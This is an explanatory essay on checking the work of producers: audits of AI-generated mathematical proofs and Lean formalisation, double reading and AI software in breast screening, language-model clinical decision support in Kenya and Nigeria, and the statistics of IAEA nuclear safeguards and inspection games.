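Human checkers also reject correct steps. One of the ten results OpenAI published in August (chapter 6 of its collection) concerns games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. If the players cannot win one game with certainty, their chance of winning *n* copies at once shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Two Polish researchers announced that a condition in one of the proof's lemmas was reversed, but they have since withdrawn the claim, as *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains.

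The lemma's procedure selects copies of the game one at a time. At each stage, it calculates the players' average chance of losing a remaining copy, given that they win all the copies selected so far. If this average exceeds a small number δ, at least one remaining copy has a losing chance above δ, and the procedure adds it to the selection. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning every selected copy by less than 1 − δ. That chance can never drop below the chance of winning all *n* copies, so the procedure must stop.

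In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol turns "win" into "lose". Sienicki and Sienicki had worked from text extracted from the PDF by software that dropped the bar. They read the condition as saying that the average chance of *winning* exceeds δ, and constructed a counterexample. Suppose δ is 0.1 and there are two copies, and the players win both 95 per cent of the time and lose both otherwise. The garbled condition holds, since 0.95 is greater than 0.1, but neither copy has a losing chance above 0.1, so the procedure has nothing to add. The counterexample correctly refutes the formula without the bar, which OpenAI's model never wrote. When they went back to the typeset page, they found no error in the lemma or in the other parts of the chapter that they examined.

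In a broader survey of the human reviews, Sienicki and Sienicki counted 18 assessments, together covering all ten chapters. None identified an error in a main result that was confirmed on further checking. This evidence is limited because the assessments did not come from 18 independent reviewers, varied in depth, and included contributions from Sienicki and Sienicki themselves. Some difficult steps had been only partly checked, and the survey lists chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, as the first priority for more work.

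Meanwhile, other mathematicians had begun to build on the results. One follow-up reused the mechanism of a proof, and another proved a stronger theorem than the one in OpenAI's manuscript. If the stronger theorem is right and makes the same assumptions, the original theorem must be true too, even if its proof contains a mistake.

### Gaps that AI reviewers missed

AI models can read a manuscript as often as its author likes. Haruhisa Enomoto, who left academia in 2024 and does mathematics mostly at weekends, relied on them heavily for his paper *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (2026). The paper concerns certain algebras with finitely many basic building blocks. Some collections of these blocks are closed under one operation, and some are closed under its mirror image. The conjecture is that, for every size *i*, there are equally many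 collections of each kind.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the proofs, and they and Claude Opus 5 reviewed the manuscript repeatedly. On 31 July 2026 Enomoto asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise the paper in Lean, which took eight days of continuous work. On the second day, this exposed gaps in the arguments for collections of sizes three and four that several independent AI reviews had not found. The gaps mattered because the paper's theorem about all algebras with at most nine blocks depends on those sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired both arguments.

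The reviews were independent in that the models read the paper separately, but Fable 5 had written the first proof for size three, and GPT-5.6 Sol had established the result for size four. A model that accepts a step when writing a proof may well accept it again when reviewing one. Lean required the missing reasoning however plausible the step looked.

The formal version then had to be checked against the prose. On 9 August, two days after the eight-day run ended, this comparison showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that were not in the paper. Further work removed these assumptions by the next day.

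### More proofs than referees

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, more than three times as many papers as the *Annals* published in the period since 2020 that the formalisation team surveyed. First Proof used 30 graders for at most 40 solutions, from four AI systems working on ten problems. At that rate, grading 722 manuscripts would take more than 500 mathematicians, each with expertise in the subject of the manuscripts they graded. This estimate is crude, because First Proof's problems were lemmas that one might give a good graduate student, and a full manuscript may take longer to grade. A manuscript with a Lean proof takes less time to check.

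Checking even one proof can take a lot of time away from other work. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes trying to read an AI-written proof about one of their own open problems, then working out a proof with the AI's help. The researcher fell behind on other work as a result and expects a flood of such proofs. Some authors already post results that nobody has fully checked. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents an AI-assisted proof as a preliminary report and states that no person has yet rederived all of its long arguments line by line.

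Buzzard has stopped reading such proofs. In July a colleague sent him a 12-page, AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, and he replied that he would look at it only in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file. According to Xena Project, he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was the right one and that the proof compiled. He had reason to be wary of his own reading, because shortly before, he had missed a false claim in an AI-written exposition of some standard theory. Another company's AI tool then refuted the claim with an explicit counterexample.

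### Estimating the errors that remain

Expert readers find many errors, but nobody can prove a bound on how many they miss. Repeated readings help only up to a point. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) went through four full audits by OpenAI's Codex. Three found errors, and the other raised only a minor issue. A clean audit can mean that no errors are left, or that the auditor has found all the errors it can.

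Comparing two readers' lists of errors gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one reader finds six errors and another finds four, three of which are also on the first list. The second reader caught half of the first reader's errors. If that reader catches half of all errors, the proof contains about eight. The two lists together contain seven, so about one remains unfound. The calculation assumes that the readers find errors independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Errors plausible enough that both readers would accept them appear on neither list, and the estimate stays at eight however many of them the proof contains.

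## Does a second reader catch what the first one missed in medicine?

Breast screening reveals some of the errors that both readers miss, which seldom happens when two mathematicians check the same proof. A cancer that both readers overlook often causes symptoms before the next screening. Doctors call a cancer found between two screenings an interval cancer. Researchers count interval cancers to estimate how many cancers a pair of readers misses, and to test whether another arrangement would miss fewer.

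### Two readers and an arbiter

In most European programmes, one radiologist looks at a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decides whether to recall her for more tests. A second radiologist then looks at the same images and also decides whether to recall her. If neither wants to recall her, she gets the all-clear until the next screening round. If they disagree, a third radiologist, the arbiter, decides, or several radiologists settle the case at a consensus meeting. A recalled woman has further scans and, if these look suspicious, a biopsy. In the United States, a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

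The second reader has no certificate to check and has to search the whole image again, so the second reading takes as much work as the first. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, call the second reading an economic burden for screening programmes, many of which are already short of radiologists. It is worth paying for only if the two readers miss different cancers, because two readers who always missed the same ones would double the cost and find nothing extra.

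A recall is much easier to check than an all-clear. Further tests usually show within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, but no quick test proves that a woman who got the all-clear is healthy, so a missed cancer may take a year or two to emerge.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what the second reading added in 99,013 screenings where the second reader did not know what the first had decided. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The second reading raised the number of cancers found by 13 per cent. There were about 1,200 second readings and six or seven false alarms for each additional cancer found.

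A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, also counted cancers that appeared within two years of screening. In 257,671 mammograms, the first readers missed 36.3 per cent of cancers. Double reading with arbitration missed 26.1 per cent, so the second reader and the arbiter caught a net total of a little over a quarter of the first reader's misses. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, a second reader as good as the first would have cut the miss rate to about 13 per cent. The actual rate is twice as high because some cancers are hard for anyone to see, and some were probably too small to see at the time.

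The Danish false alarm rate stayed at about 2 per cent, even though a second reader had a chance to recall each woman. Arbitration makes this possible by overruling some recalls. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?* (2022), audited 18 months of consensus meetings at a breast unit in Bath. The radiologists discussed 395 patients and decided not to recall 183. Of the 212 they recalled, 51 had cancer. A meeting can also overrule a reader who was right, but *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias* reports that arbitration misses few of the cancers that a reader had detected.

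British reporting systems let the second reader look up the first reader's verdict. According to the same study, blinded readers recall more women and find more cancers than readers who know the first verdict. This is probably because readers who know that a colleague saw nothing search less carefully or hesitate to disagree, which makes them more likely to miss what the first reader missed. European guidelines used to recommend blinding, but *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that the latest version makes no recommendation outside research.

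Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes English data in which cancers found only by the second reader were smaller, less aggressive and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. Finding a cancer at that stage may save a woman's life, but it may also lead to treatment for one that would never have harmed her, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis.

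### Software as one of the readers

Since the second reader has to do the whole task again, replacing that reader with software could save a lot of work. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not see the system's results. This let the researchers compare different pairs of readers on the same women. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the system found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the system alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

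Software can also catch cancers that both human readers missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 old mammograms from the National Health Service in England, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which the normal reading process had missed. It detected 54 per cent of all cancers, compared with 44 per cent for the first readers, but its false alarm rate was slightly higher (5.7 per cent against 4.8). Both detection rates are lower than the Danish ones partly because a longer follow-up adds more cancers to the count. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32 per cent and increased detection by 17.7 per cent.

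When the researchers installed the same system at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, its scores were distributed differently from those in the old data, so they had to recalibrate its threshold for recommending a recall. A miss rate measured on one set of images may therefore not hold for another, even with the same software.

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, used software to decide which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women in the Swedish screening programme to this arrangement or to standard double reading. In the first group, the software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, about 90 per cent of them, and two radiologists read the rest. This group needed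 44 per cent fewer readings than the group with standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported how many cancers appeared later.

| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
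| Share of women without cancer who were not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the software did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers. It does not establish that the software prevents them, because the 12 per cent reduction (about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other) could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the study was not powered to show superiority.

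The improvement in the third row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation counts every extra cancer found in the software group as one that standard reading would have missed. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in that group, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000 as well. Most of the extra cancers would probably have caused no symptoms before a later screening, or perhaps ever.

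*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, takes a more favourable view. It argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests real benefit. Later screening rounds could help settle the question. If the software mostly finds cancers earlier, those rounds should find fewer cancers in the women it has already helped to screen.

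MASAI's software both chose the number of readers and marked the images, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the results. Sorting by risk also gives radiologists some piles of images that contain more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that readers who know this may unconsciously change how readily they recall women.

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every examination, with software as an aid. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the software's use by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled some examinations as confidently normal. If a radiologist passed an image that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert and marked an area for a second look, but the radiologist could reject the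 alert.

From July 2021 to February 2023, 463,094 women took part in PRAIM, 260,739 of them with software support. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those who did not found 5.7. The recall rate was about the same (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), so a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. But PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the software. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups but could not rule out others. The higher detection rate also does not show how many cancers the readers still missed, because it counts only those found at screening.

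### When people follow a machine's suggestion

A blinded second reader, human or machine, forms a separate judgement. In MASAI and PRAIM, the radiologists saw the software's output, which could sway them. People who use such tools tend to defer to their suggestions even when they are wrong, which researchers call automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The experimenters controlled the suggestions and deliberately gave a wrong category for 12 of the 40 images in the main test.

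When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced, 25 per cent for the moderately experienced and 46 per cent for the most experienced. The experiment exaggerates how often this problem would arise in a clinic, because 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

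*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess the same brain scans with and without software. They looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, and in some scans the software marked a normal feature as one. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that false marks don't mislead experts, and the experiment with mammograms suggests that they do.

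People can also underuse correct advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their accuracy, but on average the AI predictions did not, even though they contained useful information.

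Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI system's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own. Suppose that one in ten patients has pneumonia, and that a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 50 per cent. If the AI system's estimate rises because of the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and the radiologist's estimate should stay at 50 per cent. A radiologist who counts it as a second, equally strong piece of evidence will arrive at 90 per cent.

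People can underuse AI advice overall and still show automation bias. A radiologist may ignore a prediction that would have helped in one case and follow a wrong one in another, and an average across all cases shows neither mistake. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI system alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. The screening trials suggest this is too pessimistic for mammography. Assisted radiologists read the images in PRAIM and for most women in the MASAI software group, and detection went up in both. A mark on the image may be easier to use well than a probability, because the radiologist can examine the marked spot.

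### A language model that checks clinicians

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' decisions. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. The checking tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. According to a later trial, this costs about four US cents per patient.

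The tool runs in the background of the electronic medical record. When a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model receives the notes so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a warning that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, but the final decision is still theirs.

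One Penda clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a boy whose condition she would have missed without the tool. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The largest reduction, 32 per cent, was in errors in taking and recording the patient's history.

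The benefit depended on getting clinicians to respond. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, both among clinicians who could see the warnings and in the comparison group, where the model ran without showing them. Penda then appointed staff to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others.

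Korom and colleagues also compared the model's final colour with the physicians' verdict. Each figure is the share of visits in which a physician found a clinically meaningful error.

| Part of the visit | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
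| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the final rating for treatment was green, meaning the model flagged no remaining problem. For investigations, such as laboratory tests, the colour had no clear relation to the number of errors. The colours were more informative about diagnosis and treatment, but physicians found no meaningful error in more than half the diagnoses whose final rating was red.

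The physicians' verdicts are an imperfect standard. When two of them reviewed the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual verdicts are therefore unreliable, but the disagreement should not favour either group because the reviewers did not know which clinicians had the tool.

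Korom and colleagues repeated the review with two OpenAI models as raters. The physicians' ratings showed 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 22 per cent fewer in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19 per cent fewer in o3's. This may be because related models tend to rate the same kind of note highly, so a model gives too much credit to changes another model suggested. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

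### Better notes and patient outcomes

All these error counts come from chart review, in which physicians judge the written record of a visit. A clinician can improve the record by adding a missing detail without improving the patient's health. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60 per cent of patients did not answer.

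A second randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, used patient outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the clinician was in.

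Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes the possibility of no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

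The chart review gave a much clearer result. The physicians rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record in 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds of a better rating on each were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had used the tool. But the trial found no difference in several decisions that it measured separately. Clinical officers prescribed antibiotics to 76 per cent of feverish patients in the tool group and 79 per cent in the other, and the tool did not lead to more diagnoses of high blood pressure or more treatment for it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient.

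Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely appropriate and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of cases, partly followed it in 57 per cent and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28 per cent of cases. A correct warning prevents harm only if the clinician acts on it, and this trial had none of the incentives that Penda had used to encourage responses in the earlier study.

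*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why notes can improve more than care does. Community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, drafted a care plan for each patient, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was the revision. The study covered 660 visits, but the comparison was properly blinded only in the last 491.

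The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and in 95 per cent of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the model's comments reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

For 59 of the patients, academic doctors also reviewed the written records. The share of plans in which they found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the physicians on site found a drop of less than 4 points, which was again not significant. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen these patients because the physicians saw serious problems or large changes in their cases, so the sample does not represent all patients. It is also not certain that the physicians on site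 were right. The academics had more training and gave the model more credit for its advice on high blood pressure, whose benefits may take years to appear. But the physicians on site had spoken to the patients and could consider things missing from the records.

Laboratory tests gave a standard independent of anyone's opinion. After the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and each group found only one patient with the condition. They dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. In that case the model had correctly advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

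The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Of these, 53 per cent would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's own plan, 35 per cent would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They were supposed to filter out the model's bad advice, but to do this reliably they would have needed some of the knowledge they lacked when they wrote their plans.

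To test whether poor notes caused the problem, Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The model's advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Fuller notes would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

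## How can a few inspectors check a state's nuclear material?

The health workers in Kano filtered a model's advice badly because they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also know less than the party they check. They verify that states use uranium and plutonium only for the purposes their agreements allow. The state is the producer, and its output is a declaration of what material it has and where. Unlike a radiologist or a journal referee, an inspector has to assume that the producer may be trying to deceive.

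### Accounts, seals and random samples

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and keep accounts of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count the items in store and measure some of them. They also put seals on containers and install cameras. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they only have to confirm on the next visit that nobody has broken the seal. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

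The inspectors look for losses above a certain size. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that uranium bombs need. The detection probability is the chance that the inspectors' sample includes at least one defective item and that their measurement shows the defect.

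Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. To divert 8 kg, the state has to empty four of them. If inspectors open *n* containers at random, each empty one stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *n*/200, so they miss all four with probability of about (1 − *n*/200)⁴. They set this equal to β, the chance of missing a diversion that they are willing to accept, and solve for *n*. For *N* containers, *d* of them empty, the answer is

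*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

For a 90 per cent detection probability, β is 0.1, whose fourth root is about 0.5623. The formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.5623) ≈ 87.5, so the inspectors open 88 containers. An exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors never opening the same container twice, gives 87. The agency commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which here means opening 11, 32 or 88 containers.

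A store ten times as large would need about 875 openings for the same 90 per cent chance of detection, because the state would still have to empty only four containers. The result also depends on the significant quantity, which critics consider too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an estimate that 3 to 6 kg of plutonium is enough for a 20-kiloton bomb, depending on the designer's skill. If the agency used 4 kg instead of 8, the state would need to empty only two containers, and inspectors would have to open 137 in the original store.

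The calculation assumes that the state cannot predict which containers the inspectors will open, and that an empty container will look empty. A state can undermine both assumptions. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing missing items with dummies and borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. To prevent borrowing, the agency can inspect several facilities at once. At fuel fabrication plants, it also makes random inspections at short notice. The operator sends details of its operations to an electronic mailbox in near real time, so its declarations are already on record when the inspectors arrive. Freivalds' test of a matrix product similarly requires the claimed product to be fixed before the checker's random choices are revealed.

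The state could also take a little from every container. If it removes 40 g from each of the 200, every item in a sample will be defective, but only 2 per cent short. An instrument that only detects radiation would not reveal the shortfall. Inspectors therefore often use quick tests on many items and precise measurements on a few.

### Measurement error in a large plant

Sampling works best when the material comes in separate items. In a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, much of the material is dissolved in liquid that flows through tanks and pipes, so inspectors have to draw up a balance. They add the plutonium that entered during the year to the opening stock, then subtract what left and what remains. The result, called material unaccounted for, is seldom exactly zero even when no plutonium has been diverted, because every measurement has some error.

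In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA usually sets its statistical tests to have a very small false alarm probability, such as 1 per cent. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the error, the agency can keep to that rate only by ignoring any apparent loss below about 186 kg. A state that took 8 kg would then set off the alarm 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if it took nothing. The chance of detection would reach 90 per cent only if the state took about 289 kg, enough for 36 bombs by the agency's own measure.

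Drawing up the balance every month would help inspectors detect a sudden theft. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, so a 1 per cent error is less than 7 kg, and inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single loss of about 24 kg. But a state could take 8 kg over a year by removing two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is a tenth of the monthly error. Adding up the monthly results would not reveal this if the error came from a badly calibrated instrument, because the same error would recur every month.

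Marvin Miller of MIT brought the problem to wider attention in 1990 with his paper "Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?" Bulk-handling facilities are plants that process material in loose form, such as liquids and powders. According to NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Miller argued that technical and political obstacles hindered effective safeguards at these plants. In 2004, however, the agency's standing advisory group called the agency's inspection rules "basically sound". Its priority was wider use of integrated safeguards, which combine all the agency's measures and allow fewer checks at some facilities in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. NPEC objected that this should not come at the expense of better accounting at declared plants. In 2014, the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention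 Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* still concluded that the agency could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time.

The advisory group's verdict does not answer the arithmetic, but a better reply is that the accounts are only one of several barriers. Inspectors also check that a plant matches its declared design, watch it with cameras and, where it handles large amounts of plutonium, may be present continuously. A state would have to get the plutonium out of the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts. This probably makes diversion much harder, but nobody can calculate the chance that a camera will reveal an unforeseen method of theft. Any detection probability for the combined system would therefore be less well founded than the one for 200 containers.

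Detection may also come too late. The agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month, according to NPEC's *Unsafeguardable*. It estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium oxide into finished metal components in one to three weeks, and plutonium metal in seven to ten days.

### Deterring violations

A check that often misses violations can still work if the risk of detection deters states from cheating. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants first to deter illegal activity and, failing that, to detect it as soon and with as high a probability as possible. Mathematicians model this as an inspection game, in which the inspector and the inspectee each choose a strategy. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, assume that any violator chooses its strategy deliberately,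 and they look for an inspection scheme that ideally makes obeying the rules the inspectee's best choice.

In the simplest version, diversion brings the state a gain *g*, and detection brings a penalty *b*. If the detection probability is *p*, diversion is worth *g* − *pb* on average, so the state does better to comply whenever *pb* is greater than *g*. If the penalty is five times the gain, any detection probability above 20 per cent is enough. In the store with 200 containers, inspectors can exceed that by opening 11 containers instead of 88. They would miss almost four in five diversions, but a state that weighed the gain against the expected penalty would not attempt one. Christiano's argument about catching fraud relies on similar reasoning.

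This threshold assumes that a complying state is never penalised, so false alarms change the result. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing. In the 8-tonne plant, taking 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 1 to 1.3 per cent. If every alarm led to the same penalty, that penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain for the added risk to deter the state.

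The timing of inspections matters too. Von Stengel (2014) extends a classic game in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Suppose there is one inspection for two months. If the inspector uses it in the first month and the state knows no more will follow, the state can safely cheat in the second. Von Stengel describes how an inspector can get the state to comply by committing to a random strategy, but only while inspections remain. Without that commitment, an inspector who expected the state to comply would be tempted to skip the visit to save money, and a state that anticipated this would be tempted to cheat.

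All these results depend on how much a government values a bomb and how much it fears punishment, which outsiders can only guess at. The IAEA's glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

### Undeclared facilities

Random samples and material balances both start from the state's own declaration. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections, but after the Gulf War in 1991 inspectors found that it had been running a large undeclared nuclear weapons programme. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional safeguards were designed to detect only the diversion of material from declared facilities. Iraq had also built covert facilities, which inspectors would not have found even by opening every declared container in the country.

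Inspectors can check a declared plant by visiting it. No single visit can show that the state has no other plants, because that is a claim about its whole territory. In 1993 the agency began a programme to get better at verifying that declarations are complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which states can sign in addition to their existing agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, a state that signs has to give more information about all its nuclear activities, from uranium mining to waste disposal, and let inspectors into suspect sites at short notice.

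If the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in such a state, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. How reliable this conclusion is depends on the chance that the search would have found a hidden plant. Inspectors can calculate the chance of detection for containers because they know how many there are, but they have no list of hidden plants to sample from.

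### Iran

Safeguards also depend on access, which a state can refuse. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore that knowledge. Inspectors who return can count the centrifuges they are shown, but they cannot determine by measurement how many others Iran made while the cameras were gone.

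Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites. The agency calculated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In February 2026, the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A second war began at the end of that month. By June, the agency had had no access to the stockpile for nearly a year, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

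Iran allowed a visit to its Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but the International Atomic Energy Agency had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote in a report of 13 November that the agency could not conclude "that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency also did not know the location of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

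This is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out. The agency would be in the same position if all the uranium lay untouched in a bombed tunnel. The agency also doesn't know where in Isfahan one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit.

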